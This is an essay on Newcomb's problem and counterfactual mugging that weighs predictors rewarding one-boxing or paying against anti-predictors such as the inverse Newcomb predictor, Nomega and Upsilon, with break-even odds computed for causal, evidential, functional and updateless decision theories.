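# Are predictors that reward cooperation more likely than predictors that punish it?

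## Newcomb's problem, anti-predictors and the quantity to be compared

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and aims. Newcomb's problem is its best-known puzzle about agents whose choices can be predicted. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) states it with the usual amounts. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted one-boxing, and she has already left.

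In most Newcomb-style problems, the predictor is called Omega and pays people who are ready to leave $1,000 behind. Several decision theories treat this as a reason to be that sort of person. Critics reply that one can also imagine an anti-predictor, who penalises the same readiness. If the two are equally likely and the sums at stake are equal, the case for leaving the $1,000 fails. The argument therefore depends on how likely each predictor is and how much money each can give or withhold.

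### What the four theories advise

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Nothing the agent does now can alter box B. If *q* is the chance that box B contains the million, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *q* is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an imaginary helpful friend who has looked inside box B. The friend would signal "take both" whether the box was full or empty, so the agent can follow this advice without needing to receive it.

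Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing has 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate. Many readers of *Scientific American* made this calculation when they wrote in about the puzzle, and *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) printed Nozick's reply to them. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both.

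Nozick distrusted choosing an act because it would be good news. He imagined a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also makes its carriers more inclined to scholarship. The man would rather be a scholar, but he takes up professional baseball because that choice would suggest that his father is the man without the disease. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice cannot change who the father is.

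Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as an attempt to justify one-boxing without also justifying the choice of baseball in Nozick's story. The agent treats its choice as the output of a decision function and asks what would follow if that function gave a different output everywhere it is run or simulated. An accurate predictor has a working model of the agent, so she has in effect already run the function in her head. If the output is "one box", box B is 99% likely to be full, and if it is "two boxes", box B is 99% likely to be empty, so the FDT agent takes one box. The gene in Nozick's story does not model anyone's reasoning, so there the same agent would become a scholar.

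Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai describes an AI that has its own source code and a list of programs, any of which might be the universe it lives in. For each output it could give, the AI works out how all of those programs would run, and it gives the output with the best probability-weighted result. It does not remove programs from the list and rescale the probabilities of the rest after an observation. In effect, it follows the policy that looked best under its prior, the probabilities it gave to possible environments before it had any evidence. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take one box.

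FDT and UDT disagree with EDT when box B is transparent too. An EDT agent who can see the million takes both boxes, because her choice gives her no further evidence about whether the million is there. An FDT or UDT agent still leaves the $1,000, because agents with that policy are the ones who usually find the box full. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the same problem as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a dying traveller only if she judges, with 99% accuracy, that the traveller will pay her $1,000 on reaching the city. Once they arrive, the driver has no way to collect the money. Newcomb's problem matters to arguments about cooperation because the one-boxer and the paying hitchhiker both honour an arrangement that nobody can enforce any longer.

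### Why the dispute turns on dispositions

Everyone agrees that one-boxers usually leave richer, but two-boxers deny that one-boxers deserve credit for this. Schwarz compares one-boxers to business class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers, but not because of their ticket. On this view, one-boxers were lucky to be given better options.

Yet a CDT agent would gladly buy a binding commitment to take one box if, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, it took effect before the predictor acted. Committing at that point causes the predictor to fill the box. So the two camps can agree on the value of a disposition, meaning what an agent would do in a given situation, whether or not the situation ever arises. They disagree about whether the profitable disposition makes the act itself rational.

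In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) builds on this gap by applying the causal test separately to acts and to characters. It can then be right to defect against a partner and also right to be the sort of person who cooperates. MacAskill also argues that the best procedure for an agent to run "depends crucially on what the world is like". Anti-predictors therefore matter to two-boxers as much as to one-boxers. An act happens once, in front of one pair of boxes, but any number of predictors can base their payments on the same disposition, and some of them might pay for its opposite.

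### Five things called anti-predictors

The simplest anti-predictor openly reverses Newcomb's rule and fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to take both boxes. This harms no one. The CDT agent takes both boxes, as always. The other three take both because two-boxing now goes with a full box, and if the prediction is right, each of them leaves with $1,001,000. They take one box in the original problem because of its rule, so they choose differently when the rule is reversed.

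A more dangerous predictor pays the agent according to what it would do in a different problem. The clearest example is the "Inverse Newcomb's Problem" in a forum post, *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*. The boxes look the same, but the million is in box B if and only if the predictor expects that the agent would take both boxes in the *standard* problem. Every theory advises taking both boxes in the inverse problem. The CDT agent leaves with $1,001,000 because it would also take both boxes in the standard problem, while the FDT agent, which would take only box B there, leaves with $1,000. Over one round each of the standard and inverse problems, the CDT agent earns $1,002,000 and the FDT agent $1,001,000.

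Commenters on the post objected that anyone can invent games that reward whatever an agent would do in some other game. One proposed a third game in which both boxes are full if the predictor expects the agent to one-box in the standard problem. The FDT agent then gets $1,001,000 and the CDT agent $1,000, which brings the totals to $2,002,000 for FDT and $1,003,000 for CDT. The result therefore depends on which games are counted and how often each comes up. This is a fair objection to the post's tally, but it gives one-boxers no reason to ignore the inverse game.

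Another commenter pointed out that an FDT agent who understood that it had to win the inverse game would two-box in the standard one. I think this point matters more for the theory.

An FDT agent facing one round of each game would expect a total of $1,002,000 if it two-boxes in the standard problem and $1,001,000 if it one-boxes there, so it would two-box. The inverse game therefore leaves FDT's reasoning intact but challenges the assumption that predictors usually reward one-boxers. Nomega, a similar predictor, pays people who would refuse a different predictor's request. One-boxers also lose in a scenario called Newcomb's Revenge.

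A lying predictor states Newcomb's rule but follows a different one. Suppose she fills box B only for people she expects to take both boxes. An agent who believes her and takes one box leaves with nothing, where a two-boxer would have left with $1,001,000. Another kind of liar never fills box B, which costs the one-boxer only the $1,000 in box A. Unlike the inverse predictor, a liar can be exposed by evidence. In Schwarz's version of the problem, many people have already played, and those who took one box almost always left with a million dollars. That record is evidence that the predictor pays as promised and predicts accurately, but it is little evidence of how many inverse predictors there may be elsewhere.

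Some anti-predictors pay agents according to which decision theory they hold. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a mind reader who gives an agent $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that the agent follows EDT. EDT and FDT agents both one-box in Newcomb's problem, but only the EDT agents get the money, so the example bears on which theory to hold, or to build into a machine, and not on whether to one-box. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report on the FDT paper, Schwarz (2018) argues that if someone is out to punish agents who use FDT, an engineer would be wise to build an agent that uses a different theory. Yudkowsky and Soares grant this but reply that a punisher can target any theory, including CDT. Their reply is weaker if the mind reader guesses the theory from an agent's readiness to one-box, because she is then paying for conduct in a different problem, and one-boxers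 have the same reason to worry about her as about the inverse predictor.

Finally, an environment can base its payoffs on what a particular theory recommends. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who keeps a copy of Fiona, their model FDT agent, and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The rule is the same for everyone and depends only on their acts, yet Fiona always loses, while a CDT or EDT agent might win. Skalse's environment, which targets a known decision procedure, is of this type. Such a game counts against one-boxing only when the copy one-boxes and the keeper punishes that act. Otherwise it counts against FDT as a theory, and the same game with a copy of the CDT agent counts just as much against CDT.

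### Weight times stakes

The direct threats to one-boxing, then, are the predictor who pays by a different problem and the one who lies. To measure them, list the environments an agent might meet and give each a weight, which is its probability or, for an agent that will meet many, its frequency. In each environment, compare what the disposition earns with what the rival disposition earns. Environments that pay both the same, such as the openly reversed predictor, drop out. The remainder are predictors, who leave the holder better off, and anti-predictors, who leave the holder worse off. A disposition pays if and only if

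(weight of predictors × gain from them) > (weight of anti-predictors × loss to them).

Dividing the gain by the loss gives the break-even odds, which is the number of anti-predictors per predictor at which the disposition stops producing a net gain. The calculations for predictors who never err are as follows.

| Environment | One-boxer gets | Two-boxer gets | Difference to the one-boxer | Break-even odds against Newcomb's predictor |
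|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's predictor | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | +$999,000 | – |
| Openly reversed rule | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | 0 | none |
| Inverse Newcomb's Problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 | 0.999 to 1 |
| Liar who secretly reverses the rule | $0 | $1,001,000 | −$1,001,000 | 0.998 to 1 |
| Liar who never fills box B | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 | 999 to 1 |

In the forum post's tally, the one-boxer gets $999,000 more than the CDT agent from Newcomb's predictor and $1,000,000 less from the inverse predictor. The post is therefore right that the CDT agent comes out ahead if the two are equally common, but only by $1,000. If Newcomb's predictors were twice as common, the one-boxer would come out ahead by $998,000 for every inverse predictor met. The post's conclusion depends on its further claim that there is no way to justify thinking one kind of predictor more likely than the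 other.

Prediction errors have little effect on the comparison if both predictors make them equally often. With accuracy *p*, one-boxing gains (2*p* − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000 with Newcomb's predictor and loses (2*p* − 1) × $1,000,000 with the inverse predictor. At 99% accuracy, the gain is $979,000 and the loss is $980,000. But if the inverse predictor is right only 60% of the time, the loss falls to $200,000, and it would take nearly five inverse predictors for every 99%-accurate Newcomb's predictor to cancel the gain from one-boxing.

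The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on the stakes. One-boxing would still have the higher expected payoff if frauds with an empty box outnumbered honest predictors by hundreds to one. But an inverse predictor a million times rarer than Newcomb's would make two-boxing better if she had $1 trillion to withhold. So an argument that anti-predictors are improbable also has to limit how much they can take. The agent's own values may provide part of that limit, because few people would value a trillion dollars a million times as much as a million. The sums above treat dollars as units of utility, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. They also assume that utility is bounded in a way that keeps expected values finite.

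What UDT recommends depends almost entirely on the inequality. Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, explains that "UDT gets the most utility" means that it gets the highest expected value by its own prior. An agent whose prior gives enough weight to inverse predictors therefore follows UDT by two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Demski doesn't specify those weights in his reply, and an agent with a badly chosen prior can maximise expected value by that prior and still end up poor.

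### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT in "fair" problems, meaning those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. This definition excludes most anti-predictors. The first condition rules out liars, and the second rules out the inverse predictor. The mind reader who rewards EDT is also excluded, because she rewards a way of deciding. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor does not care why anyone takes one box. The game with Fiona's copy also seems unfair to them, but they admit that they cannot yet say in general how to turn a game that is unfair to one theory into the matching game for another.

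*Fair problem class* (Yudkowsky 2017) defines fairness slightly differently. In a fair problem, payoffs may depend on an agent's choices and policies, but not directly on its algorithm. For example, a fair problem can pay $10 to every agent that chooses X, but not only to agents that choose X because it comes first in the alphabet. By this definition the inverse problem is arguably fair, because an agent's policy includes what it would do in Newcomb's problem.

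Schwarz objects that causal theorists do not regard Newcomb's problem as fair, because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. He concludes that there is no neutral standard by which FDT wins. MacAskill adds that the rival theories disagree about what "expected utility" means, so declaring FDT the winner in the classic cases assumes the answer to that disagreement.

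Schwarz's engineer could not use the distinction between fair and unfair predictors in any case. An agent in the world meets whatever predictors there are, so the unfair ones count in the inequality just as the fair ones do.

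## Omega and Nomega in counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the person who gives up money gets nothing in return, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where the person who gives up $1,000 collects the million. Omega, which never lies and predicts people perfectly, has tossed a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns about the game after the coin has landed tails, and Omega will never come back.

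Before the toss, being ready to pay had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and being ready to refuse had an expected value of zero. Nesov points out that someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party that would make them lose $1,000 if they refused Omega, and would then pay. The agent in his problem had no chance to do this. According to the encyclopedia entry on the problem at LessWrong, the forum where most of this debate took place, people generally agree that anyone able to precommit should do so, but disagree about whether an agent who didn't precommit should pay.

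According to both CDT and EDT, that agent should refuse. Paying cannot cause the coin to have landed heads, and it is no evidence of heads, since the agent already knows the result. According to UDT, the agent should pay, because a policy of paying had the higher expected value under the prior.

The reward goes to a different possible self, the one who saw heads, and the agent who pays no longer believes this self exists. *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a forum post, separates such cases from those in which the agent who makes the sacrifice also gets the benefit. It notes that the claim that paying has a higher expected value in counterfactual mugging depends entirely on the agent's prior. Nesov's calculation uses a prior with two possibilities, heads and tails, and one of his readers added a third.

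### Nomega and the magic box

In *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, a comment on Nesov's post, Caspian imagined a being called No-mega, or Nomega in later discussions. Nomega is as trustworthy as Omega. It works out what the agent would have done if Omega had come instead and asked for the $100. It gives $10,000 to an agent who would have refused and nothing to one who would have paid. Nomega offers the agent no choice. Like the inverse predictor in Newcomb's problem, it rewards agents for what they would do in a situation they are not in.

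Yudkowsky replied that he would get Nomega's money only if Nomega predicted what he would do *knowing* about Nomega, because without that knowledge he would have no reason to refuse Omega. Caspian then dealt with this by proposing a scenario in which the agent is told everything in advance. The agent has a magic box with a number *p* written on it. When the agent opens the box, Nomega comes out with probability *p*, and otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. The agent can precommit before opening the box.

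No policy can please both beings, since both look at the same thing, which is the agent's response to Omega's request. The expected values are:

- ready to pay Omega: (1 − *p*) × $4,950
- ready to refuse Omega: *p* × $10,000

Paying is better when 4,950(1 − *p*) > 10,000*p*, which means when *p* is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331. The break-even odds are therefore 0.495 Nomegas for every Omega, so Omega has to be about twice as common as Nomega for paying to make sense. The break-even odds for the inverse predictor in Newcomb's problem were 0.999. Most of the difference arises because Omega pays only on heads in Caspian's story, while Nomega pays every time. If Nomega also tossed a coin and paid only on heads, the break-even odds would be 0.99. A commenter who worked through the box in the original thread got a threshold for *p* of 9/29, or about 0.310, because that calculation set the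 fee at a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.

A LessWrong post of November 2020 assumed that Omega and Nomega are equally likely (*p* = 0.5). A payer then expects $2,475 and a refuser expects $5,000, so its author concluded that UDT does not recommend paying a counterfactual mugger, which is correct given those probabilities. The author felt that Omega was somehow more likely to exist than Nomega, but could not make this precise.

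In Caspian's thread, one commenter thought that bringing in Nomega was "Just Cheating" and, like the critics of the inverse game, responded by inventing another predictor, MetaOmega, who pays $10,000 to exactly those people who would get nothing from Nomega. The same commenter took Omega and Nomega to be about equally likely, which by Caspian's own figures favours refusing. I think the commenter's more useful remark is that UDT still wins in the magic box if the agent knows about Nomega. UDT recommends paying at *p* = 0.2 and refusing at *p* = 0.5, which is the more profitable policy in each case. So Nomega, like the inverse game, challenges the common belief that UDT agents pay Omega whatever else their prior contains, but not UDT itself.

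Nesov answered a similar worry by saying that one precommits only to paying in exactly the situation he described, not to giving $100 to anyone who asks. This is a fair description of how UDT works. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) uses the same method, choosing the best map from observations to actions, to argue for refusing a blackmailer who targets only people she expects to pay. But narrowing the commitment does not help against Nomega, which pays according to what the agent would do in exactly Nesov's situation.

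### When Omega has already appeared

An obvious reply is that the agent in Nesov's story is facing Omega, not holding a magic box. One commenter put the probability that Omega exists at about 1 once it appears, and thought that Nomega still almost certainly does not exist.

An agent who updates on evidence should reason about Nomega this way, but the same agent has also seen the coin. If Omega and Nomega were equally likely to begin with, the advice depends on how much of the evidence the agent uses.

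| Evidence the agent uses | Possibilities that remain | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nomega 50%, Omega with heads 25%, Omega with tails 25% | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| Omega has appeared | Heads 50%, tails 50% | $4,950 | $0 |
| Omega has appeared and the coin landed tails | Tails 100% | −$100 | $0 |

Paying is the better choice only in the middle row, where the agent takes Omega's appearance into account but ignores how the coin landed. Another commenter in Caspian's thread presented this as a dilemma. If UDT sets its policy once and never revises it, the policy has to be the best one for an agent who did not yet know whether Omega or Nomega would appear. If the agent may use what it has learned since, it also knows that the coin landed tails, so paying only loses money.

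*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) supports the demand for consistency. It compares decision theories using diagrams that show an agent's decision and the rule behind it as separate variables. The paper argues that an agent has to choose a rule instead of a single act, and also stop conditioning on its observations, to act as it would have precommitted to act. An agent that chose a rule while still conditioning on tails would choose a rule of refusing to pay. Omega's arrival is also an observation, so the agent has to stop conditioning on that as well as on the coin.

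Defenders of paying replied that an updateless agent can still do different things in different circumstances. It often behaves exactly as an updating agent would. A commenter on the 2020 post gave the example of an agent that thinks it 75% likely that it will find a sign offering $5 for pressing a red button, and 25% likely that the sign will offer $5 for pressing a green one. When the agent finds the green sign, UDT does not lower the 75%, but what the agent does on seeing a green sign has no effect in the worlds where the sign is red. So it presses the green button and gets the $5.

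The commenter expected the same thing to happen with Omega and Nomega, but the two cases differ because Nomega bases its payment on the agent's response to Omega. Handing over the $100 therefore determines what the agent would have received if Nomega had come, just as it determines what the agent would have received from Omega on heads. If the agent may ignore Nomega's payment because Nomega did not come, it may also ignore the $10,000 because the coin did not land heads. The post's author made essentially this reply, and the commenter then argued instead that Nomega takes longer to describe than Omega and so deserves a lower prior.

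A defender in Caspian's thread compared the probability of seeing Omega with the probability of seeing Omega while Nomega also watches. The second is certainly lower, but it is the wrong one to consider because Caspian's Nomega does not need to be near Omega. It only has to appear in some other possible world and know what the agent would have done in this one. The commenter who had posed the dilemma eventually granted that a response to Omega can have effects in worlds without Omega, did the calculation for the magic box, and decided that the usual explanations of why UDT pays were "incomplete and misleading". I think that's right, because those explanations leave out *p*.

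### Stipulating Nomega away

In the forum question *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, the poster is puzzled that so many people say UDT pays without mentioning Nomega. A commenter called Paul replied that people normally specify the agent's prior in a thought experiment, but a real agent presumably has a broad one, such as the universal prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. Paul said such an agent would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers.

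Paul gave no argument for the last claim. The questioner doubted that anyone knows enough to say what UDT would choose under a given broad prior, and so doubted that UDT is much use.

A different reply in the same discussion rejected the search for relative weights altogether. On this view, the thought experiment makes Omega perfectly trustworthy so that the agent will disregard every other possibility. If the universal prior turned out to favour anti-muggers, one would rewrite the thought experiment, because its purpose is to test one feature of a decision theory. The questioner objected that an agent can come to trust Omega only after it has appeared, and a UDT agent's policy does not depend on beliefs acquired that late.

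The questioner is right as long as the stipulation concerns what the agent comes to believe. The author of a thought experiment can avoid the problem by stipulating the prior instead, so that the agent never gave Nomega any weight. UDT then recommends paying, because paying has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of $0. This version also keeps the interesting question in Nesov's problem, whether an agent should care about gains to a possible self who turned out not to exist. But nobody can stipulate the prior of an actual agent, so the repaired problem doesn't show whether such an agent would benefit from being a payer.

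A critic whom the post's author addresses as Vladimir, probably Nesov, made the same argument under the 2020 post. He objected that anyone can invent such beings, and that enough of them would make any thought experiment support any conclusion, so he proposed to exclude them all. His argument is a good reason to keep Nomega out of a problem meant to test something else. It is also a good reason to suspect that UDT's advice outside such problems depends on probabilities that nobody has worked out.

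The weak point in the argument for paying is that its calculation belongs to an agent who knows about Omega's game but not about the toss, and the agent in the story is never in that position. When asked why one should set aside knowledge of the coin instead of knowledge of the game, Vladimir answered that there is no reason, since UDT aims to set aside all knowledge. Setting aside only knowledge of the coin has the advantage of making the problem solvable. He also held that an agent who knows of a Nomega that punishes payers should refuse to pay, and that unspecified Nomegas would mostly cancel one another out.

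### How much the rest of the prior matters

Another commenter on the 2020 post largely agreed with its author, calling UDT "hugely sensitive to the prior" and saying it might do almost anything in a given situation. Someone replied that CDT and EDT also depend on their priors. For example, a refrigerator could fall from the sky onto Newcomb's boxes, but nobody includes that in the calculation. According to the reply, people are just more used to ignoring such possibilities when they apply the older theories.

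But the refrigerator is safe to ignore because it is much less likely than the events in the problem, and Nomega may not be. The commenter who called UDT sensitive also noticed that the less probable a problem is to begin with, the more likely it is that something elsewhere in the prior outweighs it. Suppose an agent's prior gives Nomega one chance in a billion. If Omega has one chance in a million, Nomega cancels only about 0.2% of the gain from being a payer. If Omega also has one chance in a billion, the agent should refuse. Perfect predictors who toss coins and hand out $10,000 are improbable enough for this to be a serious worry.

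It is less serious for problems that have the same structure but more ordinary ingredients. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who is very good at predicting her, then gives his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time.

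Alice does better on average by keeping a low card hidden, even though she could save 25 cents in the moment by showing it. This is the same kind of sacrifice as paying Omega, but it requires only a perceptive opponent. At similar stakes, a Nomega who rewarded people for showing their low cards would matter to Alice only if such Nomegas were about as common as perceptive opponents.

*Embedded Agency* also notes that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A prior broad enough for that will include strange hypotheses. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski (2024) gives the example of an agent that initially thinks it is 50% likely to live in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update on evidence. If Omega were certain to visit on Earth, a UDT agent with this prior would refuse to pay whenever the lizards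 offered more than $4,950, even after finding itself on Earth. An agent that updates would dismiss Lizard World as soon as it saw that it was on Earth. Demski therefore thinks that strange hypotheses are a worse problem for UDT than for ordinary Bayesian agents, who have to worry about things like a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples.

Demski considers letting the agent update after a delay. It would follow UDT using the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything up to some earlier date, and that date would keep moving forward. This would give a rationale for the middle row of the table, which otherwise has none. If Omega had been visiting people for years, the agent would already have updated on that record and discarded the worlds where Nomega comes in Omega's place, but it would not yet have updated on today's coin toss, so it would pay. Yudkowsky had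 noticed much earlier that most people are willing to pay when Omega is a regular part of their world.

Demski illustrates a drawback of updating late by imagining that Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An agent that updates late would eventually update on the toss and stop paying. Its earlier self would have wanted to prevent this, because the weekly bargain was a good one from its perspective. Demski doesn't insist that agents ought to learn this way. He offers the principle mainly to show that UDT with a broad prior may never learn.

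One commenter doubted that the lizards would do so much damage, because they could steer a UDT agent only if the worlds that reward a policy outweighed the "anti-lizard" worlds that punish it. Demski admitted to overstating the case, but still thought it unlikely that the rewards and punishments would all cancel out. He expects that an agent with a broad prior not designed with this problem in mind will often be influenced more by worlds it is not in than by what it knows about its own.

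## Upsilon and the argument that opposite predictors cancel

Forum users have argued since 2010 about whether opposite predictors cancel, which Demski doubts. In a LessWrong thread on Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer advised a two-boxer to simply become disposed, that day, to take only box B, so that the box would contain $1 million if Omega ever turned up. Another commenter replied by describing a being called Upsilon, which also offers two boxes. Its box B holds $2 million, but only for people who would take one box from Upsilon and both boxes from Omega.

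Suppose that neither being ever errs and that Upsilon's box A also holds $1,000. An agent then needs a policy towards each of them.

| With Omega | With Upsilon | Gets from Omega | Gets from Upsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | One box | $1,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

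CDT recommends the bottom row, which never beats the top one, so Upsilon doesn't help CDT agents. The inverse predictor does, because they collect its million. Upsilon's money goes to people who two-box with Omega and one-box with Upsilon. Someone who does the opposite is $999,000 better off than them each time Omega comes and $1,999,000 worse off each time Upsilon comes. The two policies break even at 999 Upsilons for every 1,999 Omegas, or just under one for every two. An agent who will meet exactly one of the predictors should take both of Omega's boxes if the chance of Upsilon is above 33.3%. If Upsilon offered only $1 million, the break-even odds would be exactly one to one.

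Upsilon's inventor concluded that nobody can win such games by considering each problem as it arises, because an agent needs the right prior over all possible predictors before it meets any of them. Both beings are so improbable that the inventor called the comparison a "bead jar guess", forum slang for guessing the colour of a bead from an unknown jar, and admitted not knowing what to do if a real Omega appeared. In an earlier thread, from June 2010, the same commenter had made this point about counterfactual mugging and reported that Nesov did not know what he would do in real life either. The commenter added that CDT avoids this problem because it handles each choice locally. CDT's advice is indeed local, but the CDT agent in the table still comes away from both beings with only $1,000.

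A third commenter saw no paradox here. If both beings are honest about their rules, an agent who meets one has to estimate its chance of meeting the other, and a bad estimate is an ordinary case of missing information. Upsilon's inventor agreed, but added that the estimate must ignore the fact that Omega has appeared and include the chance that Upsilon might have appeared instead. This correction matters to an updateless agent who will meet only one such being. Someone who expects to meet a long series of predictors has to weigh future Upsilons against the present Omega even if they update on everything.

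### Upsilon and anti-Upsilon

A defender of one-boxing replied much as Yudkowsky had replied about Nomega: Upsilon judges a choice a person would have made without knowing about Upsilon, so good reasoners will naturally do worse with it than with Omega. The defender also thought that beings like Upsilon cancel one another, as rival gods do in Pascal's Wager. The Wager argues that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. For every agent who does well with Upsilon, another does badly with anti-Upsilon. Predictors who judge the choice in front of them matter more in practice, because the future will probably contain many rational agents who predict each other well.

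The difference in knowledge disappears for anyone who has heard of both beings, just as Caspian's magic box removed it in the case of Nomega. The cancellation is a claim about the prior, while the remark about realistic predictors is a claim about frequency and needs its own evidence.

The defender did not define anti-Upsilon, but the natural candidate puts $2 million in box B for people who would take one box from it and one box from Omega. Someone who one-boxes with Omega then gains $1,999,000 from anti-Upsilon, exactly what they lose with Upsilon. If the two are equally common, these amounts cancel, and one-boxing with Omega comes out $999,000 ahead. It is still better if Upsilons outnumber anti-Upsilons by less than half the number of Omegas. But if Upsilons were a hundred times as common as Omegas, anti-Upsilons would have to match them to within half a percent.

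Upsilon's inventor asked whether this meant that the defender's theory required a specific prior. It does, and an agent cannot easily get that prior from experience. Participants in the June thread had already tried letting the agent observe which predictor exists, instead of stipulating it. In one world, Omega appears, proves that Upsilon does not exist, and then asks for its money. In another, Upsilon appears, proves that Omega does not exist, and pays according to what the agent would have done in the first world. An agent who pays after Omega's proof therefore loses in Upsilon's world.

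The defender of paying in that exchange answered that Omega would have to prove something stronger: that Upsilon has almost no weight in *any* of the worlds the agent cares about. The critic replied that this would be very hard, because Omega would have to prove that the agent's prior had always made Upsilon less likely than Omega. So any argument about what an updateless agent should do has to address its prior directly.

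### Pairing each being with its dual

Another participant in the June thread offered such an argument. Take any mind-reading being A that does X if it predicts that the agent would pay Omega and Y if it predicts a refusal. Its dual, A*, does Y for payers and X for refusers. The participant held that under the universal prior, meeting A is about as likely as meeting A*. If *x* and *y* are what X and Y are worth to the agent, the pair leaves a payer better off than a refuser by

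(weight of A − weight of A*) × (*x* − *y*).

With equal weights, this is zero for any X and Y. The pair may still give out money, but payers and refusers get the same amount on average. The argument is attractive because it deals with Nomega, Upsilon and any even stranger beings at once, without having to list them.

The cancellation argument must not cancel Omega too. In the participant's version of counterfactual mugging, the fee is $5 and the prize on heads is $100, so being ready to pay Omega is worth $47.50 on average. Omega's opposite would give the prize to people who refuse to pay, while falsely assuring everyone that it was Omega and followed Omega's rules. Since the problem describes Omega as trustworthy, the participant gave this impostor negligible weight, which left no opposite predictor with enough weight to cancel Omega.

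The critic, who invented Upsilon, pointed out that if dishonesty lowers a being's weight, an honest being and a liar no longer cancel, and there may be many such pairs. The participant replied that nobody has told us that Nomega and its relatives are honest. If all such beings were honest, the dual would need a new definition that reverses what a being says about itself as well as what it does. Omega's dual would then truthfully announce that it rewards people who refuse it. The critic objected that this dual judges how people treat the dual, not how they treat Omega, so it does not oppose Omega, which is what duals were invented to do. They continued by email and, by the critic's later account, neither persuaded the other.

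The critic was right that a definition which changes with each objection isn't a proof, but the honest dual gives a good reason to treat Omega differently. A being who openly rewards refusal doesn't hurt people who would pay Omega, because they read its rule and refuse, just as one-boxers take both boxes when a predictor openly reverses Newcomb's rule. To hurt them, an honest being has to base its payment on how they would treat Omega, as Nomega does. Nomega also has an honest opposite, which the participant called Yes-mega and which, like MetaOmega, rewards people who would have paid. Reversing Nomega's rule moves money from refusers to payers, while reversing Omega's rule only changes what sensible people do. Omega is therefore exempt because its rule concerns how people treat Omega itself, and the prior only has to treat Nomega and Yes-mega alike.

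Stipulating that Omega is honest does not determine how many impostors there are, but the participant did not need that number to be negligible. Suppose an impostor also collects $5 on tails. A payer is then $52.50 worse off with it, on average, than a refuser, so paying Omega remains worthwhile until there are about nine impostors for every ten Omegas. An ordinary fraud, who always reports tails and never pays anybody, costs a payer $5 a visit, so paying remains worthwhile until there are 9.5 frauds for each Omega. Among strangers who ask for money because of a coin toss, the real proportion of frauds is surely far higher.

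### The table of 2026

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 forum post, applies the pairing argument to whole problems instead of beings. It responds to *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, which argues, among other things, that FDT sometimes gives the wrong advice. The disputed example is Newcomb's Revenge. In the 2026 post's version, a being called Omicron fills box B only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the same rule as in the inverse problem.

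Like Yudkowsky and Soares, the 2026 post starts from fair problems, in which predictors respond to what an agent does, not to its decision theory. Its rules also require the agent to know everything about the situation in advance, including which simulations it might be in.

Under these rules, FDT does not lose to Omicron. An FDT agent who knows that Omicron is running the game counts two copies of itself, the real one facing Omicron and a simulated one that seems to be facing Omega. If the simulated copy takes one box, the real agent can get at most $1,000. If both copies take both boxes, the real agent gets $1,001,000, so FDT recommends taking both. Omicron can make the agent lose only by simulating a copy that believes it is playing an ordinary Newcomb game, which breaks the rule about full knowledge.

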